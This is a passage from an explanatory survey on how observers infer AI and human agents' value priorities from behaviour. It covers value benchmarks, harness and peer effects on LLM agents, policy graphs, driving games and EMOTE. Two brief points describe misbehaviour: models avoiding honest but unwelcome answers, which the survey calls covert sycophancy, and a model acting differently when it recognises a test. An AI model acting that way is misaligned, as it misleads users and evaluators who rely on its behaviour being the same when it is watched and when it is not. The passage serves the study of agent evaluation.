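Dong and colleagues also gave four of the models the tasks as multiple-choice questions, in which each option was a behaviour favouring a different value. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's answers and its actions as an agent, calculated from the published rankings. The second list measures how strongly someone needs certainty and order.

| Model | Five moral values | Six values on the need for certainty |
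|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -0.10 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.20 | -0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.10 | 0.37 |

With lists this short, a couple of swaps can change a correlation a lot, but the eight correlations average only 0.20. GPT-5.4 ranked fairness fourth out of five in its answers and first in its actions. From the answers alone, an observer would learn very little about how these agents rank the values when they act.

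Asking a model about its values in general is a step further from action than asking it about concrete behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics for this contrast. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model expresses in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences as the pattern in its decisions when it faces detailed scenarios.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values and finds negative rank correlations, of -0.12 for GPT-4o and -0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing what to do in dilemmas. The stated rankings were also less consistent. Across five wordings of the question, their agreement was 0.55 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across five kinds of dilemma, the revealed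 rankings agreed at 0.76 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-4o. These figures are not strictly comparable, because changing the wording differs from changing the context, but they do show that rewording a question is enough to alter the answer.

Part of the gap between models' answers to general questions and their choices in dilemmas comes from forcing them to answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 16 values and a set of 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could reply "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions, they did so at least 48% of the time, and some did so every time. Leaving out those replies and ranking the values on the remaining firm answers raised the correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model.

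When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral replies in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They take this as a sign that many models have no clean ordering of the values in context. Another possible reason is that so few firm choices remained that any ranking was mostly noise. Instructing a model to follow its own stated ranking did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

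*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects to *Alignment Revisited* on the grounds that a choice in a written dilemma is only an answer about a hypothetical case. It therefore requires models to carry out whatever they choose. A model might pick between alphabetising 20 words and alphabetising 40, or between two questions from a public website, and then has to do the task or answer the question. Across 20 models, the study found that models avoid long tedious tasks more than long creative ones, and that they strongly avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The second effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

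A dislike of alphabetising is a taste in tasks, not a value priority. Avoiding unwelcome truths is closer to a value priority, but it has several possible explanations. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy. A model that cared about people's feelings would also avoid such truths, and so would one that put honesty first and preferred not to be in a position where honesty hurts. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what the model writes when it can't avoid the question.

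### The harness, the instructions and the other agents

The same model can rank values differently in a different harness. Dong and colleagues ran three models in a basic harness and in two or three commercial and open-source harnesses that people use for real work. In 74% of comparisons, a value's score varied by more than 1 point out of 10 across harnesses, and in 26% it varied by more than 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked authority last of the five moral values in the basic harness and second in Claude Code. This has no simple correction, because the same harness can shift two models' scores in opposite directions.

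Dong and colleagues describe these shifts as comparable to the differences between model families, which range from 0.33 to 1.25 points. That comparison overstates the effect of the harness, because the figures for model families are averages over all the values on a list, and averages vary less than scores for single values.

The harness also affects how an agent works, and an observer can mistake this effect for a priority. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, label agents' behaviour without attributing values to the agents. In their samples of two agents that fix software problems, carrying out actions made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. Gao and colleagues suggest that these gaps may come from differences in the agents' workflows and in the problems sampled, though an observer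 could take them as a sign that SWE-Agent values speed over care.

An operator can also try to set the ranking deliberately. Dong and colleagues gave each agent a target order for the five moral values, chosen to be far from its usual one. With an instruction in the prompt, agents put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, compared with one expected from a random order. With a skill, which is a file of guidance that the harness loads, the average was 3.7 when each model used the harness that worked best for it. GPT-5.4 reproduced its whole target order this way. An observer who infers priorities from such an agent's behaviour may be inferring those of whoever wrote the file.

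Other agents have an influence too. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far an agent's expressed values move when its peers' values change. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from Schwartz's survey, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it). The agent under test first read the answers of five other agents, some of which had prompts designed to make them extreme. If x is the average score of the answers it read and y is its own score, the researchers fit the line

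y = βx + c

and call the slope β the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a β of 0 ignores its peers, and one with a β of 1 moves as far as they do.

Averaged over the 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41 and Qwen3 8B at 0.56. A 4-point drop in the peers' average therefore lowers the Qwen agent's score by about 2.2 points and the Llama agent's by about 1.3. Some values moved much more than others. For the Qwen model, self-discipline and true friendship were among the steadiest, while being influential and preserving one's public image were among the most changeable. β was generally higher when the prompt described the agent as open-minded and when peers expressed the same position in varied ways instead of nearly identical ones.

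Liu and colleagues also arranged agents in layers of five, each reading the answers of the layer before, and disturbed only the first layer. If the straight-line relation holds at every step, three further layers would leave 94% of the initial shift in a value with a β of 0.98, 21% in one with a β of 0.59 and 2% in one with a β of 0.28. The experiment showed the same pattern. The most susceptible value stayed shifted, while the least susceptible one recovered almost at once.

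An observer can use the formula to separate an agent's own priorities from the influence of its peers. Suppose an agent scores 5 on a value when its peers average 3, and 7 when they average 7. The slope is then 0.5 and c is 3.5, and the agent would keep its score only among peers who also score 7. The first score alone would have suggested that the agent was indifferent to the value. But all these scores come from agents' answers to questions, and an agent whose answers echo its peers may still act on its own priorities.

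### Do these agents have priorities of their own?

There is good evidence that something in these agents is stable. Repeated runs in Agent-ValueBench gave similar rankings. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences and stronger preferences overall, so the ordering seems to become clearer as models improve. Many models choose whichever option comes first or second regardless of its content, but the researchers randomised the order and estimated this bias separately, so it doesn't explain the result.

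Some priorities are also hard to change. In a second steering experiment, based on Schwartz's ten basic values, Dong and colleagues used skills to tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 to put security last. Security stayed in the top three in all five combinations of model and harness. This is an exception to their general conclusion that skills steer agents' values effectively, and it is hard to explain if the agents have no priorities apart from their instructions.

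The other possibility is that the test creates much of the ranking. Privacy came first in the dilemmas for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on one of Agent-ValueBench's lists it was among the last three of 14 values for every model. The two tests covered different models, and privacy on a list of life values may mean time to oneself rather than protecting people's data. Even so, someone who read only that "the model ranks privacy first" would be badly misled about what to expect in other settings.

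Agreement between models is weaker evidence of real priorities than it looks, because all the models faced the same tasks. If the tasks put more at stake for loyalty than for purity, every model would tend to favour loyalty. Language models also wrote the tasks and scoring sheets and did the judging. Two of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, were among those tested. Psychologists reviewed the tasks, which reduces this risk, but they checked whether the tasks were realistic and whether the two values led to different behaviour, not whether the stakes were equal.

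A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose an agent favours honesty over loyalty in 90% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 50% of all other tasks. If it recognises 60% of the test tasks, it will favour honesty in 74% of them, and the observer will expect the same in ordinary use, where the true figure is 50%. Repeating the test gives 74% again, so high repeatability doesn't show that the result holds in ordinary use. Keeping the conflict out of the task description, as Agent-ValueBench does, removes one obvious clue. Psychologists also rated the realism of its tasks at 4.2 out of 5, but a model may still recognise a test that people find realistic. A better check is to compare tasks that are easy to recognise as tests with records of similar situations in ordinary use.

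The evidence supports only the claim that a given model, with the same harness and instructions, tends to resolve certain conflicts between values the same way each time. It doesn't yet show that the model keeps a single ranking of values across settings, and the harness results are direct evidence that it doesn't for at least some values.

### What a few interactions can show

Wang and colleagues collected about 2,500 choices from each model, and Agent-ValueBench produced more than 60,000 trajectories. A delivery firm's agent dealing with another firm's agent may see only three or four of its decisions. It can't run these tests, but it can use their results as a prior.

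That prior is more useful for some pairs of values than for others. In the Agent-ValueBench rankings, security is above hedonism for 13 of the 14 models and in all ten combinations of model and harness tested on that list. An observer can assume this order from the start and use its few observations for something else. Security is above universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, for only eight of the 14 models, and changing the harness reversed that order at least once for each of the three models tested. For this pair, the published rankings are almost no help, even if the observer knows which model it is facing.

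For a pair like that, the observer should look for different situations in which the two values conflict, with different amounts at stake. If the observer starts with no idea how often the agent favours security, and the agent favours it in three situations out of three, the observer can be 94% sure that the agent favours security more often than not in situations of that kind. With two out of three, it can be only 69% sure. The observer would learn little more from seeing the same situation three times than from seeing it once, because these agents mostly repeat themselves.

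An observer that can question the agent should allow "it depends" as an answer and give some weight only to firm replies. After offering a choice between two options, it should offer them again in the opposite order, perhaps later in the conversation. If the agent picks whichever option comes first both times, its answers show a position bias and reveal nothing about its values.

The observer should note who else was in the conversation and widen its estimate again if the agent's harness, instructions or role changes. It has an advantage over the researchers because an agent negotiating a real delivery has less reason to think it is being tested. A handful of that agent's decisions may therefore be better evidence about the next delivery than a much larger number made in a simulation.

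## Stating the result so that it can be understood and checked

A car that only has to decide when to brake can directly use a probability distribution over another driver's weights, but a fleet manager or an accident investigator needs a statement they can read and check.

A readable statement of an agent's priorities has to name the values and explain how the observer measured each one. It also needs few enough terms that a person can work through a choice by hand. Most readers couldn't do that with the seven-parameter function that best fitted players of the dictator game. The reader should also be able to work out what change in the situation would have led the agent to choose differently.

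A readable statement can still be false. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) counts an agent as behaving explicably only if a human user correctly understands its intention, so satisfying the user with a wrong explanation isn't enough. To let readers check a claim, the observer should list the observations behind it, state its uncertainty and make at least one prediction that could fail.

### Two reports on the same driver

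Suppose again that one point of efficiency stands for ten minutes and one point of sustainability for a litre of fuel. The city route then takes 18 minutes and uses 2.0 litres, and the highway takes 21 minutes and uses 1.2 litres. Roadworks add five minutes to the highway. An observer who has watched a driver make 20 trips could write either of these reports. The figures in the first come from the softmax model with a temperature of 0.2 and a flat prior.

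| | Report that a reader can check | Report that a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The driver will burn about 2 extra litres to save ten minutes | The driver is efficiency-minded but environmentally responsible |
| Meaning of the values | Efficiency is travel time, sustainability is fuel burned | Not given |
| Evidence | Ten ordinary days: 6 highway, 4 city. Ten days with roadworks: 2 highway, 8 city | "Observed trips" |
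| Uncertainty | 90% probability that the figure is between 1.2 and 4 litres | "Efficiency score: 0.67" |
| What would change the choice | The routes would be equally attractive if the highway took about 22 minutes (range 20 to 24.5) | Not given |
| Prediction | If roadworks add ten minutes, the driver will go through the city on about 94% of trips | The driver will balance both concerns as circumstances require |
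| Assumptions | The driver knows the travel times, chooses afresh each morning, makes occasional random errors and sees no other difference between the routes | Not given |

The second report is easier to read, but no set of trips could contradict it, because every highway trip looks responsible and every city trip looks efficient. Its score of 0.67 is the same estimate as the first report's 2 litres, but it has no units, so nobody can use it.

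Ten days of the longer roadworks could give evidence against the first report. If the report is right, the driver has only about a 4% chance of taking the highway three or more times in that period. After just one highway trip and one city trip during roadworks, the same method would have given a range from a third of a litre to about 15 litres, and the observer could have been only 72% sure that the driver would burn even one litre to save ten minutes. Without the range, readers could not have seen how little two trips can establish.

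Most readers will want only the first row. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* recommends short explanations that the agent expands when someone asks. For example, an agent that moved up could first say that it wanted a sponge and then, if asked, add that it believed there were sponges above it because it could see one. The other rows of the report can likewise serve as answers to follow-up questions.

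### Weights, rankings and rules

The first report gives the weights as an exchange rate between time and fuel, so a reader can predict how the driver would choose between routes the driver has never seen. These predictions work only if the driver trades time for fuel at a roughly constant rate.

A ranking is simpler and needs no units, but it leaves out how much more efficiency matters, which decides most of this driver's choices. A reader who takes "efficiency before sustainability" as a strict order would expect the driver to take the city route every day, and would be wrong about eight of the 20 trips.

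An observer could also write a rule, such as "takes the highway unless there are roadworks". This matches 14 of the 20 trips, and anyone can check it against the record. Using the weights to pick the likelier route each day does no better. However, the rule doesn't identify any values, and it treats roadworks that add one minute the same as roadworks that add ten.

*Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that observes an agent and describes its behaviour using logical relations. The program sorts actions and facts into desired, neutral and undesired, and flags actions that are perplexing given its earlier inferences. Such a list is easy to read, but it doesn't show how much of one desired thing the agent would give up for another. Botelho and colleagues concede that the program can't ensure that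 the agent really has these attitudes. It establishes only that the behaviour is consistent with them.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph is a map of what an agent does in each kind of situation, built by counting. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, use these graphs to explain agents whose programs are closed to the observer. They tested the method in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook onion soup and deliver it. The method has five steps:

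1. Record the agent at work. They used 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each.
2. Describe every situation with a few readable features, such as what the agent is holding and how full each pot is. Situations with the same features become one node of the graph.
3. Count how often the agent is at each node, what it does there and where that leads. These frequencies become the probabilities on the graph's arrows.
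4. List what the agent might want. Each "desire" d consists of an action and the set of nodes where taking that action fulfils the desire. For delivering soup, the action is "interact" and the nodes are those where the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter.
5. For every node s, calculate the "intention" I_d(s), which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil d from there.

The intention is a sum over all paths from s to a node where the agent can fulfil the desire, leaving out paths on which it has already done so:

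I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last node of the path).

Suppose an agent with an empty dish goes on to fetch soup 70% of the time and, once it has soup, delivers it 90% of the time. The intention to deliver is then 0.9 when the agent has soup and 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9) when it has only the dish. An intention in this method is therefore a forecast based on past frequencies, and it requires no claim about what happens inside the agent.

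The reader sets a threshold C, and the method attributes an intention to the agent only where I_d(s) is at least C. Interpretability measures the share of time during which the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability measures the probability that the agent fulfils an attributed intention. Raising C makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

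A reader can then ask what the agent intends, why it took an action and how it might reach its goal. In one case, an agent stood holding a dish in front of a finished pot, but its intention to deliver soup was only 0.505. Looking further into the graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that its partner was close to the plates and might have been about to take one. In that situation, the agent often left the delivery to its partner. A reader can trace each step of this explanation back to counts of what the agent did.

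### What the graphs found

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the method, gives more detailed results. In a kitchen divided by a counter, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In a cramped kitchen, it attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time.

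The 91% reliability is less impressive than it looks, because reliability averages I_d(s) only over the nodes where I_d(s) is at least the threshold C. With C set to 0.5 here, it can't fall below 50%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also calculate it from the graph, not from new runs. An agent that acted at random scored well on reliability too, because in a few situations random moves eventually fulfil a desire. In the cramped kitchen, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those situations, so its interpretability was low, which showed that it was acting at random.

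The desires in these experiments are goals, not values. Training rewarded the agents only for delivering soup, yet the method also counts putting onions in a pot as a desire, even though this may be only a step towards delivery. To infer values from such a graph, the observer would need a grounding that connects the goals to values. Gimenez-Abalos lists norms and values among future extensions in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, a 2024 outline of his doctoral research.

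It is also hard to tell from the graphs what would have changed the agent's choice, because they contain no information about actions the agent never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that working this out requires a causal model as well as frequencies.

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recordings of a car in city traffic, each about 20 seconds long. They used eleven features to describe situations and wrote a list of safe and unsafe desires. The method attributed some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. Much of that time, the intention was to keep in lane. The intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, with a reliability of 83.6%.

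The unsafe desire "Ignore stop sign" appeared 3.2% of the time and had a reliability of 90.2%. The label implies more about the car's priorities than the counts support, because the method registers this desire whenever the car seems likely to pass a stop sign without braking or stopping. The data also lacked the colour of traffic lights, and Montese and colleagues treated every light as red, so a car that rightly drove through a green light would look as if it had failed to carry out an intention to stop.

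One scene shows what can happen when the list of desires is incomplete. The car was changing lanes and braked when another vehicle cut in without signalling. The method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, wasn't on the list. Montese and colleagues think this omission probably explains the strange answer, and they plan to add such desires. They also traced a mistimed intention in the same scene to a lane divider missing from the map. They could find both faults because the explanation was so specific.

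### From intentions to priorities

A high intention may mean that the agent is working towards a goal or that the goal is easy to reach. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) proposes to separate the two using potential intention, the highest intention the agent could have if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

Suppose two cars each have an intention of 0.3 to change lanes. The first is beside a closing gap, so its potential intention, the chance it would have if it tried its best, is only 0.35. The second is beside an empty lane and has a potential intention of 0.95. The first car is doing nearly everything it can to change lanes, while the second is mostly doing something else.

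The comparison is evidence about priorities when an agent could fulfil either of two desires but not both. If one intention stays near its potential while the other falls well below its own, the agent is prioritising the first desire. In Montese's example, which is much like the scene above, a car has desires to change lanes and to stay safe. When it sees another vehicle cut in, the car gives priority to safety by braking. Montese also plans to map which intentions help, hinder or don't affect one another.

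This three-page description of work in progress reports no results. The safety explanation is a hypothetical example of the method's intended output. Even if the method works, it will at first only rank desires in particular situations. To estimate a rate of exchange between desires, the observer would still have to see how the ranking changes with the stakes.

### What a simpler description costs

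A longer description of each situation is harder to read but may capture more of what the agent responds to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured this by replacing the agent with a copy that chose actions with the frequencies in the graph. They compared a basic description with versions that added what the partner was holding, where the partner was, or both. The table shows how much of the original agent's score each copy lost, calculated from the published averages.

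| Agent | Kitchen | Basic | Partner's object added | Partner's position added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a human-like partner | Cramped | 24% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| Trained with a human-like partner | Divided | 100% | 100% | none | none |
| Trained with another learning agent | Cramped | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Trained with another learning agent | Divided | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

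In the second row, the copy delivered no soup until the description included the partner's position, and then it did as well as the original. In the last row, the longest description was no better than the shortest. The accuracy lost by using a simple description therefore depends on the agent, and adding the right feature matters more than adding many. Adding features also spreads the same observations over more nodes, which makes each frequency less certain.

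The method's own measures did little to reveal the failure in the second row. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that interpretability and reliability in the divided kitchen were much the same for all four descriptions. A graph can therefore look readable and reliable even when a copy that follows it achieves nothing.

Average accuracy can also mislead. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for moving up when a light is green and penalised for doing so when it is red. The light is rarely green. A description that merges green with yellow makes the agent's next move more predictable on average than one that merges red with yellow, but it hides the signal the agent needs to earn its reward. A summary of someone's priorities can fail in the same way if their values conflict only in rare situations and the summary merges those situations with ordinary ones.

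### People can read values into behaviour

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched videos of a simulated agent learning to cross a frozen lake with holes in it. They said aloud what they thought was happening. One goal they inferred was reaching the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in the agent's reward encoded safety.

The researchers then gave questionnaires to 34 people about two robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table towards a patient. Participants read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards before answering. The second robot's reward depended on distances and on delivering the box, but participants still mentioned safety as a goal, for example to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Hilpert and colleagues don't report how many people inferred safety in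 either study, so we can't tell how common the mistake was. The story about a patient may have encouraged the mistake.

The mistake on the lake is easy to make. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent that wants only to reach the exit still has to avoid holes, and "It wants to be safe" predicts its behaviour well on that lake. The explanation would fail on a lake where the holes were harmless shortcuts, because an agent trained there on the same reward would learn to use them.

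This matters for policy graphs because people propose the desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, since people readily understand explanations in terms they suggested themselves, but the researchers warn that guesses based on a few interactions are unreliable. The counts can show that an agent never acts on a proposed desire, but not that it fulfils one only as a by-product of something else. For example, if someone proposed "cross without falling in" as a desire, a skilled agent on the lake would fulfil it almost every time.

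### Testing the estimate

An observer can test the method on simulated agents with known priorities before applying it to a real one. For the driver, it could simulate people who would burn 1, 2 or 4 litres to save ten minutes, generate 20 trips for each, and check that the 90% range contains the true figure about nine times in ten. Passing shows that the method can recover the priorities from this much data if its assumptions hold. Simulated agents meet those assumptions by design, so passing is no evidence that a real driver does. The observer should therefore also simulate drivers who break the assumptions, for example by acting out of habit.

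Predicting choices left out when estimating the weights is a stronger test, because it involves the real agent. The observer could estimate the driver's weights from half of the ordinary days and half of the days with roadworks, then predict the rest. Poor predictions can reveal that the estimate fits only the accidents of a few trips, or that the driver's priorities are changing. However, as in the case of the Shanghai drivers, wrong weights can match behaviour exactly. A simple count of how often the driver took each route would probably also predict well, even though it doesn't identify any values, so the observer should report how well the count does.

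A new setting makes the test harder, especially if rival explanations predict different choices there. Suppose new roadworks add only one minute to the highway. The weights predict that the driver will go through the city on about half of trips, while someone relying on the earlier frequencies for roadworks would predict 80%. Twenty such trips would usually show which is right. Success would show that the estimate still works when travel times change, but not that it would work if one route became dangerous. No test of behaviour can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed driver, who wants the opposite.

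The agent's own account is a different kind of evidence, and it can help with the reversed driver if the agent is honest and knows its own priorities. The observer should ask before showing its report, since people may accept a flattering description. The question should be specific, such as how many minutes the city route would have to save to be worth another litre of fuel. The first report implies an answer of about five, with a range of 2.5 to 8. An answer in that range would support the estimate, though the driver could be repeating what he thinks sensible people say. Agreement is weaker evidence for agents built on language models, because their answers in Agent-ValueBench were poor predictors of their actions.

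If the driver disagrees with the estimate, the observer may have left something out, but the estimate isn't necessarily wrong. If he answers "fifteen minutes", he seems to care more about fuel than the observer inferred from his trips. He may be misjudging himself, or he may be going through the city to drop a child at school, with the observer mistaking this for a wish to save time.

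## Inferring and adapting while the agents interact

The driver in the route examples had only the roads to consider. When two vehicles meet where the road narrows, each also reacts to the other, so the driver's actions depend on both her priorities and what she expects the observer to do.

Suppose that two vehicles reach the narrow stretch together and decide simultaneously. A vehicle that goes first gains 1 if the other yields and loses 10 if the other doesn't, and a vehicle that waits gets 0. A driver who thinks the observer will yield with probability q expects q − 10(1 − q) from going, which is positive only if q exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. A completely selfish driver who puts that probability at 85% will therefore wait. If the observer infers from this that she values courtesy, it is wrong, since she waited only because she thought the risk of it not yielding was too high.

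The observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and judge a considerate driver to be inconsiderate. A considerate driver who is certain that the observer will wait should go first, because nobody gains if both vehicles stand still. To infer priorities from actions like these, the observer needs a model of how the driver predicts the observer's behaviour.

### Estimating drivers' priorities from games

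Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, treat each encounter in traffic as a game. The game lists the actions open to each driver and gives each driver two scores for every combination of actions, one for safety and one for progress. They look for the weights on safety and progress that would make a driver's observed action the best one, given some assumption about how the driver reasons.

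In their example, a driver waiting to turn right faces an oncoming car that speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 on safety and 0.1 on progress, and turning scores -0.9 and 1. If the weight on safety is w and the weight on progress is 1 − w, waiting is at least as good as turning when

0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w),

which gives w ≥ 0.39. This assumes that the driver correctly expected the oncoming car to speed up, as in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is the best response to the other's. Drivers who don't predict the other car at all might compare the best outcome of each action (maxmax) or the worst (maxmin). With the scores in the example, the same wait then has different implications.

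| How the driver reasons | What waiting implies about the weight on safety |
|---|---|
| Responds to what the other car will do (Nash) | At least 0.39 |
| Compares best outcomes (maxmax) | At least 0.35 |
| Compares worst outcomes (maxmin) | Nothing, since the driver waits whatever the weight |

The last row depends on an odd feature of the example, which assigns a progress score of -0.5 to turning in front of a car that slows down.

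Sarkar and colleagues fit a second way of combining the values, which they call satisficing. An action whose safety score is at or below the driver's threshold is judged only on that score, and any other action is judged only on its progress score. This is close to a minimum standard, but an action that fails the standard can still beat one that meets it. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, an action that scores 0.3 on safety would beat one that scores 0.6 on safety and 0.1 on progress.

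They applied both methods to drone recordings of real traffic at a signalised intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crosswalk. The table shows how often they could find weights or a threshold that explained what the drivers did.

| | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 1,667 | 2,441 | 288 |
| Weighted sum, any reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficing, Nash | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
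| Satisficing, maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Satisficing, maxmin | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

The 100% result for weighted sums is weak evidence that drivers weigh their values this way. When a driver has only two options, some pair of weights will explain whichever one the driver chooses, unless it is worse on both values.

The estimated weights cluster near the extremes, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that drivers mostly attend to either safety or progress rather than a mixture of the two. Their rule for selecting weights probably produces much of this pattern. When many weights fit an action, the rule selects those that give the action the highest score. In the turning example, waiting scores 0.1 + 0.4w, so the rule selects a safety weight of 1, although any weight from 0.39 up would fit. If the driver had turned, the rule would have selected 0.

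The satisficing thresholds average close to zero, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. The average may be partly an artefact, because they represent each range of possible thresholds by its midpoint. Waiting in the turning example fits every threshold from -0.9 to 1, a range whose midpoint is 0.05.

To test whether the estimates help with prediction, the researchers trained a regression tree on 80% of the games to predict a driver's weights or threshold from speed, type of location, manoeuvre and assumed reasoning. They used its output to predict whether drivers in the other 20% would wait or proceed, and repeated this for 30 random splits. They compared several solution concepts, which are rules for working out what the players in a game will do:

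- Level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 driver doesn't predict others, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers.
- Nash equilibrium, choosing the one with the highest total benefit if there are several.
- The Stackelberg solution, in which the driver without the right of way responds to the one who has it.
- A rule of always waiting, and a driver who responds to others who follow that rule.

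The estimated parameters gave more accurate predictions than fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whichever solution concept the researchers used. They call the improvement significant but show its size only in a chart. The rule of always waiting predicted badly. Weighted sums predicted better than satisficing at the intersection and roundabout, but worse at the crosswalk, where drivers are more cautious.

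It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing drivers' priorities. Higher speeds generally went with lower estimated weights on safety, and a car that is already going fast is presumably less likely to stop. A tree that predicted the manoeuvre from speed and location, without estimating priorities, might have done as well, so it would have been a more demanding comparison than equal weights.

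### Reading another agent through one's own values

An observer with its own goals could ask what would make it act as the other agent does. In *EMOTE*, a 2024 method, Senadeera, George and colleagues build an observer that does this. The method assumes that the two agents are analogous, meaning that for everything one values, there is something the other values about as much. For example, if the observer collects red pellets and the other agent collects green ones, the other agent would value green pellets about as much as the observer values red ones.

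The observer first learns its own action-value function Q, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. A second neural network, the imagination network, takes the situation s in which the other agent acted and produces an altered situation s′. Training balances two aims: the observer's best action in s′ should match the other agent's action in s, and s′ should differ from s as little as possible. For example, if the other agent turns left towards a green pellet, recolouring the pellet red would make the observer turn left too.

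The observer then treats its own values for actions in s′ as the other agent's values for actions in s. It calculates the other agent's reward for an action as that action's value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. This yields a single reward function on the observer's scale. A person can also see from the altered scene what the observer took the other agent to want.

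Senadeera and colleagues tested this in small grid games where the observer added the inferred rewards to its own so that it would take the other agent's interests into account. In two games, the observer could press a button to open a door for the other agent, and in two others it could earn points by harming the other agent. The table gives average rates, with a range for EMOTE because it had two versions.

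| Game | No model of the other agent | Earlier method | EMOTE | Hand-written translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent locked in: door opened | 44% | 99% | 83 to 99% | 100% |
| Pellet locked in: door opened | 9% | 17% | 38 to 40% | 19% |
| First harm game: agent harmed | 50% | 45% | 17 to 24% | 10% |
| Second harm game: agent harmed | 29% | 12% | 10 to 12% | 3% |

In the last column, the researchers replaced the imagination network with a rule that swapped the pellet colours and hid the button. EMOTE opened the door to the locked-in pellet about twice as often as this rule, but probably not because it understood the other agent better. EMOTE's altered scenes sometimes showed the button as one of the observer's own pellets, because the other agent kept moving towards the door behind the button. The observer may have pressed the button partly because it mistook it for something the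 other agent wanted.

In another game with two other agents, EMOTE's advantage over existing methods was small. An observer that ignored the others took an average of 2.38 and 1.66 of their pellets. One version of EMOTE reduced these averages to 1.88 and 1.25, but an older inverse reinforcement learning method achieved 1.90 and 1.26 while winning about as often.

The single answer comes from assuming that the other agent is similar to the observer, and behaviour alone doesn't support that assumption. If the observer cares a lot about its pellets, it will conclude that the other agent does too, even if that agent is almost indifferent and just has no better option. A driver with an urgent appointment who used this method would conclude that every driver who didn't brake was also in a hurry. People don't seem to reason this way about strangers, since the players in Stanley and colleagues' experiment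 had expectations of others that were almost unrelated to their own weights.

Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in two ways. If the other agent's goals are more complex than the observer's, the observer has nothing to map the additional goals onto, and its model will be crude. If the two agents' goals have little in common, such as when one collects items and the other explores, there may be no sensible correspondence between them. The method hasn't been tested on agents that adapt, because all the observed agents in the experiments followed fixed policies.

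### Social value orientation in driving

At a narrowing road, the most useful thing to know about another driver may be how much weight she gives the observer's interests compared with her own. Psychologists call this her social value orientation. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, distinguish it from values, which describe what matters to an agent, not whose gains matter. The usual measure is an angle φ, and the agent's total score is

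U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

An angle of 0° means the agent is selfish, and 45° means it weights both payoffs equally. A negative angle means it would give up some of its own payoff to make the other agent worse off.

Suppose both vehicles at the narrowing road have the payoffs given earlier. A selfish driver goes if she is more than 91% sure that the observer will yield. A driver at 45° also counts the observer's losses from a collision and its gain from going first, so she needs to be more than 95% sure. The two drivers therefore behave differently only if their confidence that the observer will yield is between 91% and 95%, and outside that range the observer can't infer their orientation from their choice.

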